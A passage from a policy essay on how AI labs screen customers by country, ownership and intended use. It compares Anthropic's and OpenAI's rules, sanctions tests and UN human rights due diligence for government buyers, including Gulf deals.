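The other method is to ask who has control at each step. The parent owns 70% of the holding company, so it can normally choose the holding company's directors. Those directors cast the holding company's 60% of the votes in the Singapore firm. The parent therefore controls that 60%, and Anthropic would have to refuse the firm.

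Anthropic did not explain in its 2025 announcement how to combine stakes, but the rule's wording and purpose favour the second method. The rule applies to companies whose "ownership structures subject them to control" from unsupported jurisdictions, and the 50% test is only one case of this. Anthropic is worried that a government could give orders to the parent, and the parent could pass them down through its votes whatever its share of the dividends. Multiplying the stakes would also make the rule easy to avoid. A parent that owned 79% of one company, which owned 79% of a second, which owned 79% of the customer, would control all three but have an economic interest of only about 49% in the customer. Under the current text, control is enough by itself, so Anthropic could refuse the Singapore firm even if it did multiply the stakes.

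US sanctions law uses a similar test. Under the Treasury Department's 50% rule, a company counts as sanctioned if one or more sanctioned parties together own at least half of it, directly or indirectly. The Treasury applies this test at each level of ownership instead of multiplying the stakes together, so if the parent in the example were sanctioned, the holding company and the Singapore firm would count as sanctioned too. The Treasury's threshold is slightly stricter than Anthropic's because a stake of exactly 50% is enough. A joint venture split equally between a sanctioned company and an American one would therefore meet the Treasury's threshold but not Anthropic's. However, the Treasury's rule counts only ownership, while Anthropic's also covers control by other means.

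The Commerce Department adopted a test like the Treasury's in its Affiliates Rule, which it published a few weeks after Anthropic's announcement. The rule would apply the licence requirements for companies on the Entity List and certain other government lists to any business they own at least half of. The department suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. For now, a foreign subsidiary is not subject to these controls simply because its parent is on a list.

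Both government rules start from lists of named parties, while Anthropic starts from whole countries. Most Chinese companies are on no US list, so even if the Affiliates Rule were in force, both government rules would let their foreign subsidiaries buy, but Anthropic would still refuse them.

### Chinese-owned companies in Singapore

Other labs have set different limits. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and both labs confirmed it. The three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged links to the Chinese military, though Alibaba is challenging its listing in court. According to The News International's account of the investigation, *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026), the sales were lawful because US controls applied to particular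 entities and places, and Singapore was not a restricted destination.

OpenAI said it blocks direct access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its safeguards and watch for misuse. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," the company told the newspaper. Google said that its services were available in Singapore and Hong Kong, that its terms prohibited distillation, and that geographic limits do not stop skilled actors.

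OpenAI's position has merit apart from the sales it allows. A subsidiary in Singapore may be an ordinary business with local staff, and a lab that serves it through an API can see at least some of what it does. The News International reports that one of the labs, apparently OpenAI, suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba after detecting possible distillation, so monitoring evidently caught something. But Anthropic had already given distillation as a reason to refuse such companies, and copying a model on a large scale is probably easier to detect than a security agency's occasional request for a few names.

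OpenAI has also tightened its control over intermediaries. Since 20 November 2026, according to EconoTimes, it has required services that connect users directly to its models to get its approval, meet its safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. These requirements could prevent some of the same indirect access as an ownership rule without excluding customers because of who owns them.

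Companies can also get around an ownership rule. In *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, Chang (2026) notes reports that Ant Group and ByteDance reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services, after which Anthropic stepped up its detection efforts.

The Pentagon's list concerns military links, and distillation is a commercial and strategic problem. None of these disputes was about how governments treat their critics. A rule written for military, commercial or strategic reasons may protect dissidents, but only if it happens to exclude the governments that target them.

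### Which governments are on the lists

Anthropic's list, *Where can I access Claude?*, covers Claude, while OpenAI's and Google's lists cover their developer interfaces. The table shows the status of a few countries on these lists in the first half of 2026.

| Country or territory | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran, Belarus | No | No | No |
| Venezuela | No | No | Yes |
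| Myanmar | No | Yes | No |
| Mali, Nicaragua, Eritrea, Sudan | No | Yes | Yes |
| UAE, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Azerbaijan, Rwanda | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Google does not entirely refuse people in countries missing from its list, because its page suggests that they try the same interface through Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform. That may explain how Google could describe its services as available in Hong Kong, which is not on the list.

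The lists exclude some of the world's most repressive governments. Anthropic's is the strictest of the three, and leaves out Myanmar, Eritrea and Nicaragua as well as China and Russia. But how governments treat their critics does not explain the overall pattern. All three labs leave out Cuba, Iran and North Korea, which have long been under broad US sanctions. Anthropic says its regional restrictions reflect "legal, regulatory, and security risks", and it justifies the ownership rule by citing the threat from "adversarial nations".

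Governments on good terms with Washington are mostly eligible. Saudi Arabia is on all three lists, although its agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. So is the UAE, even though Anthropic has attributed the ghost-written UN testimony to Emirati officials. If the reason for refusing Chinese companies is that their government can make them serve its security agencies, the same reason applies to companies in several Gulf states.

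Commercial pressure is also likely to be greatest in countries the rule does not cover. US law and politics already discourage American labs from selling to Chinese or Russian security agencies. But a wealthy partner government can offer a large contract with the US government's approval, and Anthropic's ownership rule would not help the company refuse it.

Defenders of the rule can reply that it was not meant to be a lab's only safeguard. It covers customers whose governments are hostile and able to compel them, and the usage policy covers everyone else. That is a fair description of how Anthropic's policies fit together, but it concedes part of the argument for a bright line. If a lab cannot trust or check a Chinese company's promises, it needs to explain why it can rely on those of an Emirati ministry. The reason may be national security, since the United States has less to fear from the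 UAE than from China, but that distinction does not protect an exile whom Emirati officials are pursuing.

A more ambitious defender would keep a simple rule but change the list, refusing states with a serious record of abuse whatever their relations with Washington. This would answer the objection directly, but the lab would lose much more in sales and would have to decide which records were bad enough. Each decision would invite lobbying from governments and customers, the kind of pressure a simple rule was supposed to avoid.

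### People in the excluded countries

Refusing service to everyone in a country also excludes its dissidents. Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location* says users of Claude.ai must be physically in a supported location and have a phone number from one to log in. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* says the company blocks customers who pay with methods from unsupported countries and may suspend accounts used there. Even a traveller with an established account may have trouble logging in.

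AI models are useful to civil society. Meduza, a Russian news outlet operating in exile in Latvia, used one to translate its article on Anthropic's rules into English. A similar newsroom inside Russia could not use Claude for this without breaking the terms. Its journalists could try a VPN and a foreign phone number, as Iranian propagandists did, but if the lab closed their account, they would find it harder to replace than a state institution would.

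The rules may also be affecting exiles. Meduza and EconoTimes describe the policy as depending on a person's location rather than citizenship. Yet Meduza links to its earlier report of users who said they lost their accounts after identity checks showed a Russian passport. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) found similar complaints about Chinese passports. One user passed a review on 31 October and lost the account after a second review on 12 November. Others kept their access after showing Chinese passports, which suggests that Anthropic has no blanket ban on them.

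These reports come from the users themselves, and Anthropic had published no totals for checks or closures by 12 November. It may have had other evidence that some of these people were in an unsupported region or using resold access. But a critic who has fled China or Russia will often have only that country's passport, so a lab that treats a passport as a sign of location will misjudge where some of the people it might want to protect are.

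The strongest argument for refusing whole countries is that a lab often cannot tell a dissident from a police officer. Both may connect through a VPN from the same city and ask about the same protest. If Anthropic opened Claude to everyone in China, it would also admit the police units and state security bureaux that have already used the model against critics. A lab may reasonably decide that helping them would do more harm than refusing everyone else.

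The US Treasury has for years licensed some communications software and services for ordinary Iranians despite its sanctions, and a lab could in principle make similar exceptions for rights groups and independent media that it has vetted. The vetting would be dangerous for people still inside the country, because they would have to give their names to a foreign company and trust it to keep them safe. Vetting organisations in exile would be easier.

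Most of the harm to individuals comes from the location ban. The ownership test adds little beyond shutting out employees of the excluded companies. OpenAI bans locations but has no ownership test, so it can serve the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese technology giant while refusing a human rights lawyer in Shanghai. OpenAI can argue that it is better able to enforce its rules in Singapore, but the policy would be an odd choice for a lab whose main concern was civil society.

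## Judging each customer and each use

A lab can also start by assessing the buyer instead of the country. Much of the business-and-human-rights field holds that a seller should ask which government body wants the product, what that body would use it for, and who could stop misuse. A vaccination programme and a secret police force may answer to the same president, but refusing to supply the programme does little to restrain the police and harms patients.

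Judging each customer can also exclude some that a country rule would allow. For example, the country lists of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't rule out an Emirati ministry, but it might fail a review of its own conduct.

### The UN Guiding Principles applied to a sale

Most of the method comes from the UN *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles describe a responsibility to respect human rights that applies to every company wherever it operates, "over and above compliance with national laws". They are not a treaty, and they leave legal liability to national law.

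A lab cannot justify a sale just by showing that the sale or the customer's use was legal, because a state that has made it a crime to insult the president can describe tracking down critics as law enforcement. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a think tank, warns in *Anthropic's line in the sand* (2026) that companies can undermine human rights if they rely on governments' narrow interpretations of what is lawful.

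How a company should respond to a harm depends on how it was involved. A lab causes harm if its own conduct produces it, for instance by publishing users' private conversations. It contributes to harm if its engineers tune a model to rank protesters for arrest and the police then arrest them. If a ministry buys a general-purpose assistant and secretly uses it to compile files on journalists, the lab may have done neither, but the harm is still "directly linked" to its product through a business relationship.

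A lab can move from being linked to a harm to contributing to it. The principles count omissions among a company's activities, so a lab that ignored repeated warnings about the ministry might have become a contributor. A contributor must end its contribution, use its influence to reduce the remaining harm and help provide a remedy. A company that is only linked to the harm should still try to prevent or reduce it, but it has more freedom to decide how.

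The severity of a harm depends on its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and whether anyone can undo it. If a security service uses a model to find one exile's brother and then tortures him, the scope is small but the harm is very severe.

The principles give no formula for combining severity with likelihood, but under them a company that cannot deal with every risk at once should begin with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreversible. A 2% chance that a model leads the police to an exile would therefore come before the near-certainty that it will mistranslate some tax forms, though a commercial risk register might rank them the other way around.

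To understand these risks, a lab should consult the people who might be harmed. Where that is impossible or unsafe, it can consult independent experts, including human rights defenders. It should assess the risks before it takes on a customer, and again when the product, the relationship or the political situation changes. A lab with millions of accounts cannot do this for each one, but the principles allow a company in that position to start with the areas of greatest risk. For a lab, these would include security agencies and surveillance contractors.

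Leverage is the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is causing the harm. A lab has some leverage if the customer would find its model hard to replace, and it can try to gain more by offering incentives or acting with other labs. If it lacks the leverage to prevent or reduce the harm and cannot get it, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing whether leaving would itself hurt people's rights, as cutting off a hospital overnight might.

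Under the principles, a relationship is "crucial", and so harder to leave, if it provides something essential to the business that the company cannot reasonably get elsewhere. Their example is a product or service, which suggests a supplier more than a customer. A lab would struggle to claim that one interior ministry's money was irreplaceable. The worse the abuse, the sooner the lab needs to see change. If it stays while the abuse continues, it should be able to show what it is doing to reduce the harm, and it must accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences.

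### The State Department's questions for sellers

In September 2020, the US State Department issued guidance based on the principles for American companies that sell products with surveillance capabilities to foreign governments. Official extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US State Department issues guidance on implementing UN Guiding Principles* (2020) describe the guidance as voluntary. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, has since referred exporters to it in *Human Rights FAQs* (2023).

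The US State Department's human rights guidance for exporters of surveillance products is older than today's AI models, but its definition of a covered product is broad enough to include them. According to *US State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters of Surveillance* (2020), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the guidance covers products with "intended or unintended" surveillance capabilities. One test is whether a customer could use the product, without modification, to draw sensitive conclusions about identifiable people from a set of data. A general-purpose language model can do this with a folder of messages.

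The seller should review the record of the agency that will use the product, as well as the state's. The seller should find out whether the agency has targeted journalists or minorities, how close it is to the security services, and whether it has misused similar products. Possible sources are the State Department's annual human rights reports, the press, local organisations and US embassies.

The guidance also takes an agency's country into account, however. Its warning signs, or red flags, include weak courts, laws that give the state access to company data without safeguards, requirements to store data locally, and state control of telephone networks. A health ministry with a clean record could work in a country where all of these are present. The seller must investigate a red flag and weigh it with everything else it knows, but a red flag does not by itself require the seller to abandon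 the deal.

If the end user is a private company, the seller should find out how much control a government has over it and whether the product is likely to reach someone else. The guidance also recommends changing the product, for example by removing capabilities before sale or restricting it to an authorised purpose. It recommends cloud access over on-premises installation, and licence keys that need regular renewal over permanent ones, so that the seller can cut off a customer. The seller should repeat its review before renewing a licence and report publicly on its due diligence at least once a year.

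Applying all this to AI still requires labs to devise some methods of their own. The US State Department's *Risk Management Profile for AI and Human Rights* (2025) confirms that companies can use the UN principles for AI systems but describes AI-specific guidance on due diligence as under-developed. The Global Network Initiative similarly complains that many existing AI risk assessments rest on broad ideas of safety or ethics and do not explain clearly how to find risks to human rights. It recommends that companies and governments use international human rights law as their common standard, with particular attention to free expression, privacy and non-discrimination. Under that standard, a lab would ask what a customer could do to a particular person's rights, as well as whether the model is accurate and secure.

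### What the usage policies prohibit

A lab's usage policy already rules out some uses for ordinary customers, regardless of the outcome of a review. Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced new versions of their policies in November 2026. The table compares their rules on the uses that matter most to civil society.

| Use | Anthropic, in force from 12 November 2026 | OpenAI, in force from 20 November 2026 |
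|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Customers may not track people "without that person’s consent", including their online activities and associations, or build tools for doing so | Customers may not "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" private or sensitive information without authorisation |
| Profiling | No dossiers meant to "harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm"; no secret scoring of people's trustworthiness | No classification of people by "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data" |
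| Censorship | Customers may not identify "specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization" | No separate rule, but a general ban on interfering with people's "exercise of human rights" |
| Impersonation | No fake people, news outlets or organisations that mislead audiences about who is behind a message | No "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation"; no confusing use of a real person's likeness without consent |
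| Policing | Customers may not use the model to make or suggest decisions to investigate, arrest or charge someone | No law enforcement use "without our review and approval" |

The two labs would probably agree about the worst cases in the threat reports. Both policies rule out the deepfake videos of exiles in Canada and the fake Swiss NGO that Emirati officials created. The policies differ more on ordinary police and intelligence work.

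Anthropic's policy mainly lists forbidden activities. It bans tracking people without their consent, so a police force cannot get around the ban by claiming a good purpose. The ban on building surveillance tools would cover the consultant who wrote Lakana 360. The policy still permits some work for the police, such as legal research.

OpenAI requires approval for all national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses. The previous version of its *Usage policies* required approval for national security and intelligence but did not mention law enforcement, so the November change extended the rule to ordinary police forces. OpenAI says it considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments, which is close to the case-by-case review that the UN principles call for. The policy does not name the customer's human rights record as a factor, although "the partner"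 could include it.

OpenAI's wording has two gaps that matter for exiles. The general privacy rule protects "private or sensitive information", which may not cover an activist's public posts, though the separate ban on inferring sensitive attributes should stop a customer from sorting those posts by their writers' politics. OpenAI also says the principles that govern approved security work rule out "mass domestic surveillance", but a government's surveillance of 20 exiles in Toronto is neither mass nor domestic. OpenAI could still refuse to approve it, but that phrase alone would not require a refusal.

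Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the new wording draws on misuse the company saw over the past year, including surveillance and influence operations. Most of the changes clarify existing rules. For example, Anthropic gathered its restrictions on fake accounts and fabricated news sites from several sections under one heading. The people behind the Emirati and Iranian operations were therefore breaking the old rules too.

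*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in November 2025 and found substantial differences in how strict and specific they were. The study was mainly about what the terms mean for academic researchers, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced their policies. Still, it suggests that a customer whose project breaks one lab's rules may find another lab whose rules are looser or vaguer.

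Anthropic and OpenAI can also relax their standard rules in contracts with particular governments, so an outsider cannot necessarily tell from the published policy what a ministry may do.

### Three buyers from one state

Suppose a state has jailed journalists and sent agents to follow exiles. Its health ministry wants a model to summarise patient notes in public clinics. Its interior ministry wants one for translation. A government contractor wants one to analyse social media. All three ask the same lab for API access.

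Nobody has accused the health ministry of targeting critics, so the lab's main concern is the ministry's connection to the security services. The lab should ask whether the police can demand clinic records without a court order, and whether they already have a link to the ministry's database. Clinic records show who came in with a broken arm on the night of a protest, and who has HIV, which an interrogator could use as blackmail. The clinic could not take this information back once the police had it.

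Anthropic and OpenAI both allow customers to summarise medical notes. Anthropic exempts internal summaries from its stricter rules for medical uses. If the model recommended a treatment, Anthropic would require a qualified person to review the recommendation and the patient to be told that AI was involved. OpenAI forbids customers from automating high-stakes medical actions without human review.

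The lab should refuse to help build a search by patient name across every clinic, or a tool that matches patients with the national identity register. The makers of Lakana 360 matched phone users with Mali's biometric register to identify them. The ministry could instead remove names from the notes before they reach the model and have clinic software restore them afterwards. The lab could reasonably agree if the ministry used that design, limited access to clinic staff and signed a contract that forbids sharing data with the police. If the ministry insisted on an unrestricted account that other departments could use, the lab should refuse.

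The lab first needs to know what the interior ministry wants to translate. Visa instructions and emergency advice for tourists are harmless, and better translations would help the people who read them. But translating messages from a detained journalist's phone could do harm. In the Syrian case, translation allowed a Chinese-speaking operator to approach possible informants in Arabic.

Under Anthropic's standard policy, the ministry could not use the model to monitor a suspect's messages without the suspect's consent, even in a police investigation with a warrant. OpenAI might approve such monitoring for some police forces, and a warrant from an independent court would be a good reason to do so. In this state, a warrant offers little protection because judges have helped to jail journalists.

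The lab could offer a narrower product that translates a fixed set of public forms and notices and does not accept bulk uploads. It could also require annual renewal and let an independent body, if the country has one, inspect the logs. If the ministry accepts, the remaining risk is small. If the ministry says it needs to translate secret material and cannot say whose, the lab should refuse, because it cannot assess the harm and has no reason to trust the ministry, given its record.

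The contractor describes its product as "public sentiment analysis". The lab should ask for the names of its government clients, a copy of the contract and an example of the finished report. A weekly count of complaints about the water supply in each district would be useful to a government without exposing anyone. Anthropic's policy permits aggregated or anonymised analysis of this kind.

The lab should refuse if the report names the people who complain, estimates their political views or records which of them live abroad. S2T's platform did this kind of sorting. Technical limits could make the acceptable version safer. The contractor could remove usernames before it sends posts to the model, and the lab could permit only totals for groups above a certain size. But the contractor would still hold the original posts, and it could add the names back or use another model for the rest of the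 work. A lab should therefore sell only if it knows who the final customer is and has good reason to believe the description of the project, which will rarely be the case in a state like this one.

The government might offer one large contract that covers all three projects. The lab should separate them, because the UN principles do not let a company offset harm in one place with good works elsewhere, so improving clinics would not excuse helping the government keep files on the opposition.

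### When agencies share their tools

A health ministry could lend its account to the police, or the president could merge the two agencies' data offices after the lab had signed the contract. IHRB notes that tools created for national security often end up in domestic use, and that some governments later used pandemic contact tracing for surveillance. A supporter of country-wide refusal can argue that the government's agencies are effectively a single customer.

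How easily a tool can move between government agencies depends partly on what the lab sells. The police would gain little from software that only summarises one clinic's notes, but an unrestricted API account would be useful to any agency. A contract can name the agency and staff allowed to use the tool, and cloud access lets the lab end the arrangement if the government reorganises. The State Department guidance calls for a new review when political or social changes make misuse more likely.

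These measures fail if no agency can refuse the security services. The guidance partly reflects this, since it treats a government's record as a red flag when it is poor enough to make misuse a credible concern. In the worst cases, a careful review of each agency would lead to much the same result as refusing the whole state. The two approaches still differ over countries where a health ministry or a data-protection authority has some independence. Supporters of country-wide rules need to explain why patients who rely on such a ministry should lose the benefits of access. Case-by-case review, in turn, requires evidence that these agencies would remain independent even if the president ordered them to comply.

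### Ordinary tasks and hidden purposes

Much of what models do for repressive agencies looks like ordinary office work. The unit behind Arman had Claude build a web interface, as many businesses do. Translation and summarising are even harder to class as repression. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 *Usage Policy Update* that its own earlier exceptions for police back-office and analytical tools had sometimes made it hard to tell what was permitted.

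The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, made a related objection to the US State Department's *Draft U.S. Government Guidance for the Export of Hardware, Software and Technology* (2019). In its *Comments US State Department Draft Guidance Export Surveillance Technology* (2019), ITIF argued that surveillance depends more on how a customer uses a product than on the product itself. That is a good reason not to label every language model a surveillance product, but it also supports reviewing each use, since the lab can learn so little from the product alone.

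A lab can often make the distinction by looking at the data and the recipient instead of the task. For a translation project, it can ask whose words the customer will translate, how the customer obtained them and who will read the result. For a coding project, it can ask what the finished system will do and whom it will affect. The consultant in Mali removed a warrant check, which could look like a small edit to anyone who did not know the software's purpose. These questions work best when a ministry has to explain a project before it signs a contract. They are much less useful for a consumer account, and the lab still needs a way to check the answers.

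ITIF also argued that many companies lack the means to judge whether a foreign agency is likely to abuse human rights, and asked the government to provide more help. That is a serious problem for a small software firm, but a frontier lab that can negotiate with defence ministries can afford regional specialists. Under the UN principles, a company's effort should match its size and the severity of the risk. The harder problem is the incentive to approve a valuable contract. Giving the final decision to people whose pay does not depend on sales would help, as would advice from exiles and rights groups who know the agency.

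### Whether anyone can check the assessment

Outsiders can judge a country list by reading it, but they can judge a lab's private assessment of a ministry only if the lab publishes something about it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI commits to doing so in its usage policy. A lab could approve nearly every application and still truthfully say that it had reviewed each one.

The UN principles call for more openness than this. Companies whose work creates a risk of severe harm should report formally on how they deal with it, in enough detail for readers to judge whether the response is adequate. In March 2026, IHRB recommended that Anthropic adopt and publish a comprehensive human rights policy and join the Global Network Initiative. It also called on the company to explain how the US military had reportedly used its technology in the war with Iran.

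Labs have some good reasons for secrecy. A detailed report could reveal which exile groups they consulted, or show an agency how to get through the next review. The principles allow a company to withhold information that would endanger people or breach legitimate commercial confidentiality. A lab could still name the agency, describe the permitted use and the main safeguards, and have an independent reviewer check the parts it keeps private. If the agency's name must also stay secret, the lab could publish how many government applications it received and how many it refused.

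## Serving partner governments under conditions

The case for engagement starts with governments' need for AI. Democracies use it to defend power grids and hospitals against cyberattacks, and a parliament can hardly supervise a technology that its government has never used. OpenAI argues along these lines in its *Principles for National Security Partnerships* (July 2026), warning that the balance of power could shift against human rights and the rule of law if authoritarian states obtained advanced AI while the United States and its allies went without.

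A lab that accepts a government as a customer can write limits into the contract, build safeguards into the product and find out what the agency using it is trying to do. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, argued in the company's February 2026 newsletter *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* that the advantage will go partly to whoever "sets the defaults" for how people use AI. In a paper on security from its programme for partner countries, OpenAI says it can support countries that would prefer to build on "democratic AI rails" rather than authoritarian versions of AI. If a lab turns such a country away, the country may buy from a supplier that sets no terms.

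The argument is easiest to accept for a country with independent courts and a free press, because the lab's terms are only one safeguard among several. In a state that jails its critics, those terms may be the only safeguard, so their content and the lab's ability to enforce them matter much more.

### OpenAI's partnership principles

OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) states that the company's principles cover all its present and future national security and law enforcement work, including its contract with the Department of War. OpenAI published them while expanding cyber-defence work with Australia, Japan, France, Poland and several other democracies, none of which presents a difficult decision about access.

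Under OpenAI's principles, being an ally or partner of the United States is "not enough on its own" to make a government eligible. OpenAI acknowledges that some important partners do not fit a framework based on democracy, and says strategic alignment may count in their favour but should not be decisive. It also considers how democratic the country is, whether it respects human and individual rights, how strong its oversight and legal accountability are, and how risky the particular deployment would be.

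OpenAI does not assign weights to these factors or set a minimum for any of them. Two reviewers could read the text correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about the same Gulf interior ministry, if one stressed its value against Iran and the other its treatment of dissidents. Even when a partner is eligible, OpenAI will not support any use on its list of exclusions.

The list includes high-stakes decisions made without proper human judgment. A model may not decide that someone meets the legal standard for surveillance or arrest, or automatically trigger such a decision. The principles require the human role to be real, since busy officials may approve whatever the system suggests. A similar rule covers the use of force, although OpenAI does not exclude all work on military targeting. OpenAI also refuses to help governments commit gross violations of human rights or get around elections,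 audits and legal limits on their power.

Mass domestic surveillance is the item that matters most to civil society, and OpenAI defines it more broadly than the name suggests. The definition covers "unauthorized or unconstrained" domestic monitoring, inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people to disadvantage them, retaliating against people for lawfully exercising their rights, and fabricating evidence. OpenAI sets no minimum number of victims, so a ministry that used a model to punish one journalist for an article could break the rule.

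However, much depends on local law. Where criticising the rulers is a crime, the police may well be authorised to monitor the journalist, and the article may not count as a lawful exercise of rights. The principles do not specify whether OpenAI would judge lawfulness by that state's laws or by international standards.

The definition also gives little protection to exiles. It applies to a government's surveillance of "its own population or other people within its jurisdiction", which seems to leave out a dissident who has moved to London. The ban on gross violations would cover a plot to kill the dissident, but probably not daily monitoring of their posts and friends. In a reply to Amnesty International in June, OpenAI (2026) said it designs its commercial models' behaviour to prevent "persecution", a word with no geographical limit. A rule in the principles against surveillance of critics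 abroad would be clearer.

OpenAI expects to settle such questions case by case. It compares the process to common law, in which judges' earlier decisions guide later ones. Suppose OpenAI approved a translation tool for one police force on condition that an outside auditor could read the logs. It should apply the same condition to a second force with a similar record, or be able to explain the difference.

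Courts, however, publish most of their important judgments, and the losing side can usually appeal. OpenAI promises to share its precedents "with the company", as far as legal and security obligations allow. A group of exiles might not learn that OpenAI had approved a ministry, and would have no procedure for contesting the decision.

OpenAI may narrow, suspend or end a partnership, or reconsider the partner's eligibility, if the partner's conduct shows "sustained or systemic misalignment" with the principles. The wording does not require OpenAI to act. It is also unclear what would follow a single grave incident, such as one abduction, though OpenAI could refuse to support the use involved. The principles set no deadline for a decision and do not commit OpenAI to making its decision public.

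OpenAI leaves most supervision to public bodies. It says it is not the right institution to oversee governments, and accepts that it may see little of what happens in highly sensitive settings. But it says it should not deploy powerful systems where nobody suitable can oversee their use. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) offers democratic oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits over a year, and promises to help them test tools for examining the records behind AI-assisted decisions. The findings would stay with the oversight bodies and authorised officials.

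OpenAI's condition of independent oversight could work well where a parliamentary committee has the power to summon a spy chief. The UAE has hereditary rulers and a national council whose role is largely advisory, so it is hard to see which Emirati body could independently oversee the security services. If OpenAI applied the condition strictly, it would have to turn down most security work there.

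### The government exception in Anthropic's policy

A single sentence in Anthropic's usage policy covers government customers. Anthropic may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt its restrictions to the customer's "public mission and legal authorities". The contract's restrictions and accompanying safeguards must be adequate, "in Anthropic's judgment", to reduce the harms that the policy addresses. The same sentence was already in the version that took effect in June 2024.

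The policy does not require the government to be democratic or to have a good human rights record, though Anthropic could consider both when it decides whether the safeguards are adequate. The sentence also leaves all the ordinary prohibitions open to negotiation, so a contract could in principle relax the bans on tracking people without their consent, suggesting whom to arrest, and picking out content for a government to censor.

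Anthropic gave an example of the exception in 2024, when it announced that "carefully selected" American intelligence agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as work against human trafficking or early warning of military activity. It kept its other restrictions, including those on censorship, disinformation, weapons and malicious cyber operations, and promised to evaluate its partnerships regularly. Anthropic later agreed looser terms with the Department of War, so the 2024 list is not a permanent limit on what it will allow.

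If Anthropic gave the same exception to a government that pursues its exiles, it could allow the abuse that most needs preventing. A security service that watches a dissident in Berlin is collecting information abroad, usually with its own government's authorisation, and would call this foreign intelligence. To protect exiles, the contract would need a separate rule against targeting people for their journalism, religion or peaceful politics, wherever they live.

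ConductAtlas' *Governmental Customer AUP Carve-Out*, an entry on a website that tracks company policies, criticises the clause because Anthropic alone judges what is adequate and need not disclose the exceptions it grants. The criticism is fair, and OpenAI has published far more about how it decides. But Anthropic's default rules are stricter, so a ministry that signs an ordinary contract is not allowed to track anyone without consent, at home or abroad.

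### OpenAI in the Gulf

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, from May 2025, announced a cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi that would draw one gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. OpenAI's local partner was G42, an AI company whose chairman was the UAE's national security adviser. The UAE would make ChatGPT available nationwide, use OpenAI's tools in government, healthcare and other sectors, and invest in OpenAI's data centres in the United States.

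The announcement described the wider programme as "rooted in democratic values" and emphasised coordination with the US government, but it included no human rights conditions. The cluster was the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus under an agreement between the US and UAE governments, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reported that the UAE has since decided to spread the campus over smaller, hardened sites because Iran named it as a target.

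In November 2026 OpenAI signed four more agreements in Abu Dhabi. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), a text from the UAE's state news agency, reports that the state oil company ADNOC will use OpenAI's models across its operations and that the sovereign investor Mubadala will use them to analyse investments. It also reports a five-year agreement with Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, that covers government, business and education.

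The fourth agreement is with the Abu Dhabi government itself. Its Department of Government Enablement is converting a set of regulations into a form that AI systems can read, so they can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. The first pilot, with the emirate's food safety authority, covers food imports. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) reports that, according to a senior official, the partnership began early in the year, so it predates OpenAI's principles.

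These safeguards suit the task. An importer whose shipment was refused could ask which rule the system had applied. Issuing food permits is also far removed from the work of the secret police, so someone who judges each use separately would probably approve the project.

The agreement with Inception42 is harder to assess. It covers "government" in general, and the announcement does not exclude the police or the intelligence services. OpenAI's usage policy requires the company's approval for national security and intelligence work, so a request from a spy agency should trigger a review under the principles. The announcement does not explain how Inception42 would pass such requests on, or whether OpenAI could see how each agency used the products. OpenAI did publish its red lines for its contract with the Department of War.

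Almost everything the public knows about the November agreements comes from the Abu Dhabi authorities. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) is an independent report, but it relies on the emirate's media office for the terms. Readers therefore have the customer's description of the safeguards and no outside check on it.

Under OpenAI's own principles, "regimes unaccountable to their populations" should not decide how governments use AI, which is a serious criticism of such deals. OpenAI can reply that it is selling administrative software and keeping security work under separate review. But the Emirati officials whom Anthropic linked to the fake NGO and the ghost-written UN testimony did much of their work with ordinary writing tools, so it may not be possible to separate administrative uses from repressive ones.

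Saudi Arabia is building data centres on a similar scale. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that Humain, a company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, plans more than six gigawatts of capacity and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors. The Saudi newspaper notes that the Gulf's projects depend on foreign partners, including OpenAI. Selling computing power to a lab can give the Saudi government influence over that lab, even though it does not give the government a model to use against its critics.

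### Anthropic and Gulf investment

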